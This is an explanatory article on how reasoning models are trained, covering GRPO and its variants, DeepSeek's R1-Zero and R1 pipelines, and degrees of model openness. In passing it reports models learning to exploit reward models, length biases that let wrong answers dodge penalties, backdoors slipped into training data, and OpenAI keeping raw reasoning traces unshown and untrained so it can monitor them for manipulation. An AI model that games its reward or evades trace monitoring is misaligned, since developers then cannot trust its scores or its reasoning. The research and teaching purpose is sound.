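# Reasoning training in open-weight and closed AI models, and how far it can be copied

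## Reasoning models, instruction tuning and degrees of openness

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long line of reasoning before giving its final answer. Developers produce this behaviour through further training, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish most of its method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose parameters anyone could download, and other developers, most of them also Chinese, have since released similar models. Benchmark scores alone cannot settle whether outsiders have copied what the closed laboratories do, partly because people use the word "copy" to mean several different things.

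### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which the developer pretrains to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous quantity of text. After each prediction, pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text, but the continuation may not be helpful. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

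Instruction tuning turns a base model into something people can use. The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to the base model GPT-3. The team hired 40 contractors to write example answers to users' requests, covering about 13,000 prompts, and trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 more prompts. The team used these rankings to train a second network, a reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

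The contractors preferred the tuned model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned one with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. But the training signal is still human opinion, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that it came mostly from their own contractors and researchers. A contractor can tell whether a summary reads well, but it is much harder to tell whether a two-page calculation is right by looking at it.

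### What reasoning training changes

Reasoning training scores a model's answers with an automatic check instead of an opinion. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1*. For mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with a stored reference answer and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For programming problems, it runs the code against a set of tests. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it is difficult to determine automatically whether a proof is correct. The check also saves computation because it removes the need for a reward model, which is usually a whole language model with a different output layer, as the researcher Sebastian Raschka points out in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*.

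The reasoning model also learns from its own attempts, 16 per question in DeepSeek's case, instead of imitating solutions written by people. A learning rule called GRPO makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The preference stage of instruction tuning uses the model's own text too, but only after people have shown the model what an answer should look like. Guo and colleagues argue that human solutions can hold a model back, because people tend to leave out the backtracking and checking that led them to the answer.

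An invented example shows the difference in form. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5. An instruction-tuned model might write:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both, so the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

A reasoning model would first produce a reasoning trace, which its developer may or may not show to the user:

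> There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. Wait, 15 is on both lists, so I counted it twice. There are six multiples of 15 (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90), and 53 − 6 = 47. I'll check this on 1 to 15. The multiples of 3 or 5 are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, which makes seven, and 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, so the method works.

It would then give the answer, 47, perhaps with a tidy explanation. Both models are right here, as most would be on a question this easy. But a model that answers directly and leaves out the overlap will give 53, while a model that writes a trace first can correct that mistake before answering. The checker tests only the final answer, so it would give full marks to a nonsensical trace that happened to end with 47.

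| | Instruction tuning | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Example answers and human rankings of outputs | Questions with a known answer or a set of program tests |
| Signal | Closeness to the examples, then a predicted human preference | Pass or fail on an automatic check |
| What is rewarded | An answer people like | A correct result, by whatever route |
| Typical output | The answer, often a few hundred tokens | A trace of up to many thousands of tokens, then the answer |
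| Compute at answer time | Low | High, and higher for harder questions |

On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, Guo and colleagues found that R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. The two models come from different companies and differ in much besides their reasoning training, so the gap in accuracy is weak evidence by itself. Better evidence comes from a test in which DeepSeek let GPT-4o answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer. This used more tokens in total than R1 did but hardly improved accuracy. The 16 attempts were separate, so they could not correct one another or build on earlier work as the lines of a single reasoning trace can.

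DeepSeek has also trained one base model both ways, which allows a fairer comparison. It used DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, to make V3 by conventional post-training (everything after pretraining) and R1 by a process centred on reasoning. V3 scored 39.2% and R1 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American exam for high school students. Their ratings on the competitive programming site Codeforces were 1134 and 2029. V3 did slightly better on a test of following formatting instructions, with 86.1% to R1's 83.3%. The comparison does not fully isolate reasoning training, because R1 also had some instruction tuning, partly on V3's data. R1-Zero, a sister model given only the checked-answer training, comes closer. It scored 77.9% on AIME but only 46.6% on the instruction test, below the base model's 58.6%, so reasoning training alone does not produce an assistant.

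### What OpenAI disclosed, and DeepSeek's answer

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The accompanying post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, also called the reasoning trace. It also reports that accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question. On AIME, with one attempt at each problem, GPT-4o solved 12% and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. An appendix gives GPT-4o's score as 9.3%, the figure DeepSeek later used.

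That was most of what outsiders learned about the training. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training details, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI (2024) spent about a page on data and training in the system card, the safety document released with the full model in December. It listed public datasets, paywalled and specialist material from partners, and custom data made in-house, but gave no quantities and did not explain how it scored the model's attempts. The wording in OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* the following year was just as general. The most useful thing OpenAI revealed may have been that the approach worked and kept improving with more computing power.

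The company also withheld the traces themselves. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary, and developers paid for reasoning tokens they could not read, which the programmer Simon Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Among its reasons, OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the raw trace for signs of, say, manipulation, and thought this would work only if it did not train the trace to look acceptable. It did not want to show users a trace without that training. It also cited competitive advantage, and hiding the traces does prevent rivals from training on them.

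Alibaba's Qwen team released an early attempt at an open-weight equivalent of o1, QwQ-32B-Preview, before DeepSeek released R1, but it scored only 50% on AIME. R1 scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. On the 2025 exam, whose problems appeared after R1's training, R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15 and o1 averaged 12.0. The comparison partly uses OpenAI's own numbers, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China. But in late January 2025, R1 tied with o1 for first place in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, and published an account of the training with detailed settings, including the learning rate.

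### Closed, open-weight and fully open

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service or chosen partners. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is a current example. Customers send it text and get text back, while Anthropic keeps the parameters.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is among the strongest at the end of 2026. Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). By the measure in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the model trails the closed frontier by 93 days. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, ran it at its three levels of reasoning effort and could save the reasoning trace each time, so users can read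 the reasoning and decide how much of it to pay for. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with far more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. This indicates where the effort went but doesn't give enough detail for anyone to rebuild the model.

People often call such models open source, which is misleading. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Some models also have licences that restrict their use. Under Kimi K3's licence, for example, companies selling access to the model need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026).

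A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the American non-profit Ai2, was the leading fully open reasoning model when it appeared. *Olmo 3* (2025) provides the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage, so researchers can trace parts of the model's reasoning back to text it learned from. On Ai2's reasoning tests, the model came close to Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five fully open base models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. NVIDIA publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models, and Lambert uses them to illustrate that openness is a matter of degree.

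### Three meanings of "copy"

People who say that an open-weight developer has copied o1 may mean only that its model matches o1's scores. A match on one benchmark does not guarantee a match on another. R1 matched o1 on AIME but got 30.1% to o1's 47.0% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. It is also hard to tell from equal scores how a developer reached them, since it could have used the same method, a better one, or a shortcut such as training on a stronger model's answers.

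Reproducing the method is a stronger claim, which requires another team to follow the same procedure on its own model and get a similar improvement. No outsider can establish this for o1, because OpenAI has not published the procedure. DeepSeek's method may be close to OpenAI's or quite different. Reproducing R1 is more feasible because DeepSeek described much of its method, but Lambert counts DeepSeek's models as open-weight, not open source, and a team that wants to try the recipe has to find its own questions and write its own code. With fully open models, anyone with enough computing power can follow the whole recipe and check whether it produces a similar model.

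Even with a complete recipe, repeating a training run does not normally produce exactly the same weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that the obstacle is rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100 again, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Training consists of an immense number of such sums, and different chips carry them out in different orders, so the weights end up slightly different. An outsider who repeats the run therefore cannot prove that the developer used the data it declared and did not, for instance, add a few documents that plant a backdoor.

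Donaghy and colleagues got round this by fixing the order of every operation, which slows the computation somewhat but lets anyone replay a single training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result exactly. They propose "fully auditable" as a further degree of openness. However, their model is a 1.6-billion-parameter base model, and the audit covers only pretraining. Reasoning training should be harder to repeat, because the model samples its attempts at random. If one early token differs between two runs, a right answer can become a wrong one, and the runs then train on different text.

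## Reinforcement learning from checked answers

DeepSeek has published enough for outsiders to follow a full step of its reasoning training. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a program checks them. The learning rule, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then updates the model based on how each answer's score compares with the group's average. Training repeats this thousands of times.

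### One training step

In *DeepSeek-R1*, one round of sampling produces 8,192 answers, 16 for each of 512 questions. *Nature* published a version of the paper in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplement lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

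The checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it can make mistakes, for example when a correct answer is in a form it does not recognize. To reduce this risk, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite mathematics questions so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question gives the answer's form as k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19.

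The next step turns the scores into advantages. An answer's advantage measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Because correct answers are rarer than wrong ones in this group, each correct answer pushes the model three times as strongly as each wrong one.

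If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programmers usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the eight answers, even though generating them used computing power. This is common with hard questions. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get all eight attempts wrong in 66% of groups, and all 16 wrong in 44% of groups of that size. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model on a question it never answers correctly.

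Uniform groups can also do harm if the score has a second component. *EFRame* (2025) describes what happens when a developer adds a small bonus for, say, brevity. If all eight answers are wrong and the four shortest get a bonus of 0.01, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.005, so the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Those are the same advantages as in a group with four right answers and four wrong ones. A bonus meant only to break ties therefore has as much effect as correctness would, and the model learns to give short wrong answers.

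### The GRPO objective

The training program splits the 8,192 answers into 16 batches and updates the model once on each. By the second batch, the model already differs slightly from the version that wrote the answers. Most of the machinery in GRPO deals with this difference. Training adjusts the parameters, θ, to increase the following quantity:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

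$$r_{i,t}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(i,t)}{p_{\text{old}}(i,t)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the questions and their groups of answers.
- $n_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $t$ is a token's position in that answer.
- $p_{\text{new}}(i,t)$ is the probability that the current model gives to token $t$ of answer $i$, given the question and all the tokens before it.
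- $p_{\text{old}}(i,t)$ is the probability that the version which wrote the answer gave to the same token.
- $r_{i,t}$ is the ratio of the two. It starts at 1, and a value of 1.1 means that training has made the token 10% more likely.
- $A_i$ is the advantage, which is the same for every token in an answer.
- $\varepsilon$ sets how far the ratio can move before clipping takes effect.
- $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting.

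The objective multiplies the ratio by the advantage, so it grows as the tokens of a good answer become more likely and as those of a bad answer become less likely. Clipping limits this growth. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, the clip function turns any ratio below 0.8 into 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 into 1.2. A token in a correct answer therefore brings no further gain once it has become 20% more likely, and a token in a wrong answer brings none once it has become 20% less likely. The limit exists because a handful of answers is a noisy sample, and one lucky guess shouldn't change the model much. The min in the formula selects the unclipped ratio when a token has moved far in the wrong direction, such as when a token from a correct answer has become much less likely, so training can still reverse the change.

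DeepSeek itself used a very different setting, with ε at 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage for R1. This puts the upper limit at 11, so a token can become 11 times as likely before clipping starts. The lower limit is −9, and a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative, so there is no clipping on that side. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a lower ε cuts off the learning signal from many tokens and that a higher one can make training unstable.

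The last term compares the model with a reference model, a frozen earlier copy. For each token, GRPO estimates the drift as

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{new}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{new}}}-1$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the token. This is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the current model finds a token half as likely as the reference model does, the drift is 0.31. DeepSeek multiplied it by a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way over a full run. Both Yu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues removed the term altogether. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty matters when the score comes from a reward model, because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. A program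 that compares two numbers doesn't have that weakness, and without a reference model the training needs less memory.

### What GRPO drops from PPO

GRPO is a simplified form of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning rule in instruction tuning. It keeps PPO's clipping, and its main simplification is to drop the value model, also called the critic, a second network that predicts the final score from a partial answer. PPO uses these predictions to calculate a separate advantage for each token. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself and has to be trained alongside it, whereas GRPO only needs the average score of the group.

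Reasoning models also make a critic's task particularly hard. The *Nature* supplement argues that a long trace often revises or contradicts its beginning, so the early text is a poor guide to whether the final answer will be right. The two rules also apply the drift penalty differently. PPO subtracts it from the score at each token, so the total penalty grows with the length of the answer, which may discourage long reasoning.

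DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on competition mathematics, using a small model that uses 2.4 billion parameters at a time. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the default value of λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions. Once DeepSeek tuned λ, PPO came close to GRPO. In *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Raschka describes another team that trained a reasoning model with plain PPO and a simple right-or-wrong score. GRPO therefore seems to need less compute and be easier to set up than PPO, but reasoning training also works without it.

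### The R1-Zero experiment

With R1-Zero, DeepSeek tested how much a model could improve from checked answers without any example solutions. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek used a short template to tell the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave no advice on how to reason. The score gave equal weight to getting the answer right and using the tags. DeepSeek did not use reward models for these tasks because it had found that the model being trained learns to exploit them in long runs.

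Training lasted 10,400 steps. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 for the rest. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to the original o1's 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised R1-Zero's score to 86.7%, slightly above o1's score by the same method. The *Nature* version gives the final single-attempt score as 77.9%. It also reports that accuracy and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek raised the token limit, which may partly explain why this score is higher than the first version's 71.0%.

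R1-Zero was weaker at programming contests, with a Codeforces rating in the first version of 1444, against 1843 for o1. In mathematics, most of the improvement came on hard problems. The *Nature* supplement divides the MATH collection of competition problems into five difficulty levels. Accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90% over the run.

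The answers also grew much longer, although the score did not directly reward length. Liu and colleagues gave the same 500 MATH questions to the base model and to R1-Zero. Correct answers averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 after it, while wrong answers went from 1,039 to 8,206. Wrong answers were probably longer partly because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

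R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-trace. DeepSeek-V3-Base had learned mostly from text in those two languages, and the score did not penalize unclear writing or mixed languages. DeepSeek later trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an added score for the share of words in the right language. The model's language stayed consistent, whereas mixing got worse during training without the added score. Mathematics accuracy was about the same, and programming accuracy fell slightly. R1, the model DeepSeek meant people to use, was trained with this added score and went through several further training stages.

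### The "aha moment"

The best-known result of the experiment is a line from an unfinished version of R1-Zero. Partway through an algebra problem, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and then went back over its steps. DeepSeek presented this as evidence that a model can develop new ways of reasoning when training rewards only correct results. It also counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

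These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The list includes "but" and "however", which occur in all sorts of writing. Longer answers also contain more of almost every word. If R1-Zero's answers grew about eightfold, as they did in Liu and colleagues' test, a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words might mean those words were no more common per page than before. (The two measurements used different questions, so this comparison is rough.) The spike in "wait" also came close to when DeepSeek doubled the token limit and answers suddenly got longer.

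A more direct objection is that base models already reflect. In a blog post soon after R1's release, Liu and colleagues reported self-correction in the output of every base model family they tested except Llama 3. They had not yet tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. For their later paper they ran it on 500 MATH questions, and it too produced reflective passages, including "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." To avoid counting stray words, they accepted a passage only if both a keyword search and a second language model identified it as reflection.

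This behaviour may have come from the pretraining data. According to the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek's data included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers on purpose. The base model had therefore been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning, some of it by other language models, before reinforcement learning began.

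Yu and colleagues report a result closer to DeepSeek's original claim. When they trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B, they saw virtually no checking or backtracking at first but clear examples later. They give sample answers, not a count. Liu and colleagues searched more thoroughly, drawing eight answers to each question and counting the question if any of them contained reflection. Their test would detect a behaviour that appears in only a small share of answers, which someone reading samples from a training run could easily miss. The two findings therefore may not conflict, and most likely training made a rare behaviour common. Whether it also gave the model new abilities is a separate dispute, which depends on what the base model can solve in many attempts.

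It isn't clear how much the reflection helps, either. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with reflection to those without. On nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. But a model may be more likely to write "let me recheck" when its answer is already going wrong, in which case reflection could be useful and still appear more often in wrong answers.

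### DAPO

Teams that tried to repeat R1-Zero on smaller models often got worse results than DeepSeek. Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started from Qwen2.5-32B, which DeepSeek had also trained with its method. DeepSeek's version scored 47% on the 2024 AIME, while their own first attempt with plain GRPO reached only 30%. They suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper. Their improved method, DAPO, reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's version. They added the changes one at a time:

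| Change | Problem it addresses | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound but unfinished reasoning counts as wrong | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | Answers become too alike | 38% |
| Penalize length gradually near the limit | The model gets no warning before the cut-off | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | Tokens in long answers count for too little | 42% |
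| Replace all-right and all-wrong groups | These groups teach nothing | 50% |

DAPO's change to clipping gives unlikely tokens more room to grow. With ε at 0.2, training can raise a token's probability from 0.01 only to 0.012 before the limit takes effect. A token that starts at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which is above any possible probability, so clipping doesn't restrict its rise. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens while likely ones grow, and after a while the answers in a group are nearly identical. DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8, because lowering it would let training push some tokens down to almost nothing. The later version of DeepSeek's paper gives a much looser ε of 10, which may have been one of the details that other teams were missing.

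The length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily until the cut-off at 20,480. The last change in the table, which Yu and colleagues call dynamic sampling, brought the largest gain. Before each update, the program discards every group of answers that are all correct or all incorrect, and draws new questions until the batch is full. This required more sampling but fewer updates. The team reports that total training time hardly changed.

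The smaller gains deserve some caution. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and three of the five changes added about that much or less. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which removes most of the luck in sampling answers but not the luck in the training run itself. They warn that small differences in data or settings can grow into large ones. The order of the changes also matters, since a later change may benefit from earlier ones. The overall rise from 30% to 50% is much less likely to be due to chance.

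### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues found two errors in the GRPO formula. One comes from dividing by the length of each answer. In the example with eight answers, each wrong one had an advantage of −0.58. If a wrong answer is 200 tokens long, each token's share of the penalty is 0.0029. At 2,000 tokens, the share is a tenth of that. A model can therefore reduce the penalty per token for a wrong answer by making it longer. For correct answers, the model has the opposite incentive, because a shorter answer gets more reward per token.

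This suggests a less flattering explanation for growing answers, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than models trained only on correct ones, so the incorrect answers do seem to be responsible for the growth. Liu and colleagues also found that all five popular open-source versions of PPO they checked divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not call for it, so teams that avoided GRPO may have had the same bias without knowing it.

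It is less certain that the bias affected R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the objective in a compact form that uses the probability of the whole answer and doesn't divide by length. Liu and colleagues criticize the formula in the earlier DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, and the equation in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't show which formula DeepSeek's code followed.

The second error comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the advantages. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the advantages triple. Very hard and very easy questions therefore get more weight than questions the model solves about half the time.

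The fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. In the example, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25, and the sum over tokens is divided by a constant instead of by each answer's length. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as an older method, RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Accuracy was similar, so the main benefit of Dr. GRPO is that the model wastes fewer tokens. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after scores had mostly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter.

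*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers are getting longer without getting better. The case against the difficulty weighting is less clear. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates 6,000 questions with a realistic spread of difficulty. Only 17% of GRPO's total push went to questions that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, so these were far from dominating the training. GRPO also learned relatively faster on hard questions than Dr. GRPO and brought the hardest quarter to a solve rate of 99%, which may be what a developer wants. However, the simulation treats each question as a separate one-parameter model, so it leaves out how progress on one question would help or hurt others in a real language model.

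### Changes to the ratio: Qwen and MiniMax

Alibaba's Qwen team changed a different part of the formula. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces GSPO, which replaces the separate ratio for each token with a single ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i=\left(r_{i,1}\times r_{i,2}\times\dots\times r_{i,n_i}\right)^{1/n_i}$$

GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose an answer has four tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.85. GRPO treats each one separately, and the first is well outside the usual limits. Their product is 1.09, and the fourth root of that is 1.02, so GSPO treats the whole answer as almost unchanged. It either clips the entire answer or leaves it alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this fits the scoring, since the checker gives one score to the whole answer.

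The change matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open-weight ones. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A small update can send a token to different experts, and its probability may then change abruptly. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes how these shifts can build up under GRPO until training collapses. Averaging over a whole answer smooths them out. Averaging also helps when developers generate answers with one program and train with another, as they usually do, because the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. GRPO normally requires developers to recompute the probabilities in the training program, but the Qwen team says GSPO can skip this step.

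GSPO also has drawbacks. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that with one ratio for all tokens, the method can no longer adjust for individual parts of an answer, and that it often needs tight clipping limits, which can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) makes a similar objection and proposes dividing the trace into segments. There is also some doubt about why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts Qwen model once with a method close to the original GSPO and once with a version that kept the clipping but did not multiply the advantage by the ratio. The learning curves mostly overlapped. In that test, at least, the benefit seems to have come from leaving out answers that had drifted too far, with the weighting adding little.

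The Chinese company MiniMax introduced the CISPO rule with its M1 model in 2025 to address a side effect of clipping. In GRPO, a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes the limit. Words that begin a change of approach, such as "wait", are often unlikely at first, so their ratios move quickly and they tend to stop contributing early. CISPO caps the ratio and uses the capped value as a fixed weight, so every token still contributes.

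### Rules in use in 2026

The Qwen team says GSPO laid the foundation for improvements in its Qwen3 models, and other researchers were using the rule in 2026. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains AI agents on a series of different tasks, uses it at every stage because token-level ratios become unstable over long sequences of actions. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* uses it to train models that write and answer peer reviews. These are research projects, so they are only indirect evidence of what the largest open-weight developers use. *What Broke & Why*, from November 2026, still presents GRPO as the standard rule and Dr. GRPO and DAPO as versions with one or two terms changed. GSPO also keeps GRPO's central step of scoring a group of answers and comparing each with the average.

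## The full training pipeline of a reasoning model

R1-Zero can solve hard problems but is a poor assistant. To make R1, DeepSeek added readable examples, general data and a second round of reinforcement learning, one after another. By 2026, DeepSeek and several other developers were instead training a separate specialist model for each kind of task, then training one model to match all of them.

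### R1's four stages

For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* describes four stages:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style and fine-tuned the base model on them, meaning that it trained the model to imitate their text.
2. The model practised on questions with checkable answers, using GRPO and the added score for keeping to one language.
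3. DeepSeek had the model write new solutions and kept only the good ones, a technique known as rejection sampling. It mixed these with general data, such as writing tasks, and fine-tuned again.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning combined checked answers with scores for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage, with these results:

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
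|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers a judge prefers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The first stage improved the model's math as well as its writing. Imitating a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. DeepSeek says this was still below R1-Zero's score because there were so few examples, but R1-Zero had also completed a full run of reinforcement learning, which this model had not yet started.

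The second stage closed most of that gap and hardly changed instruction following. Code editing improved most in the third stage, when DeepSeek added software engineering data. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on some tests, including the 2024 Chinese high school mathematics olympiad (78.8% versus 88.1%) and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% versus 75.8%).

For the last stage, DeepSeek trained two reward models. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers and scored only the final answer. To build those pairs, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each one four times and kept only those with a clear winner. The order of the answers was shuffled because a judge can favour whichever comes first. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the reasoning trace as well as the final answer. OpenAI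 said it wanted to avoid putting this kind of pressure on the trace.

The stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400, to keep the model from learning to exploit them. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0 still rose by about 25 points. Some of this gain may not reflect better answers, because AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge and R1's helpfulness scores also came from a language model's judgements. DeepSeek collected those judgements with the same prompt format as ArenaHard, a similar test on which R1 gained 17 points.

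### From stages to specialists

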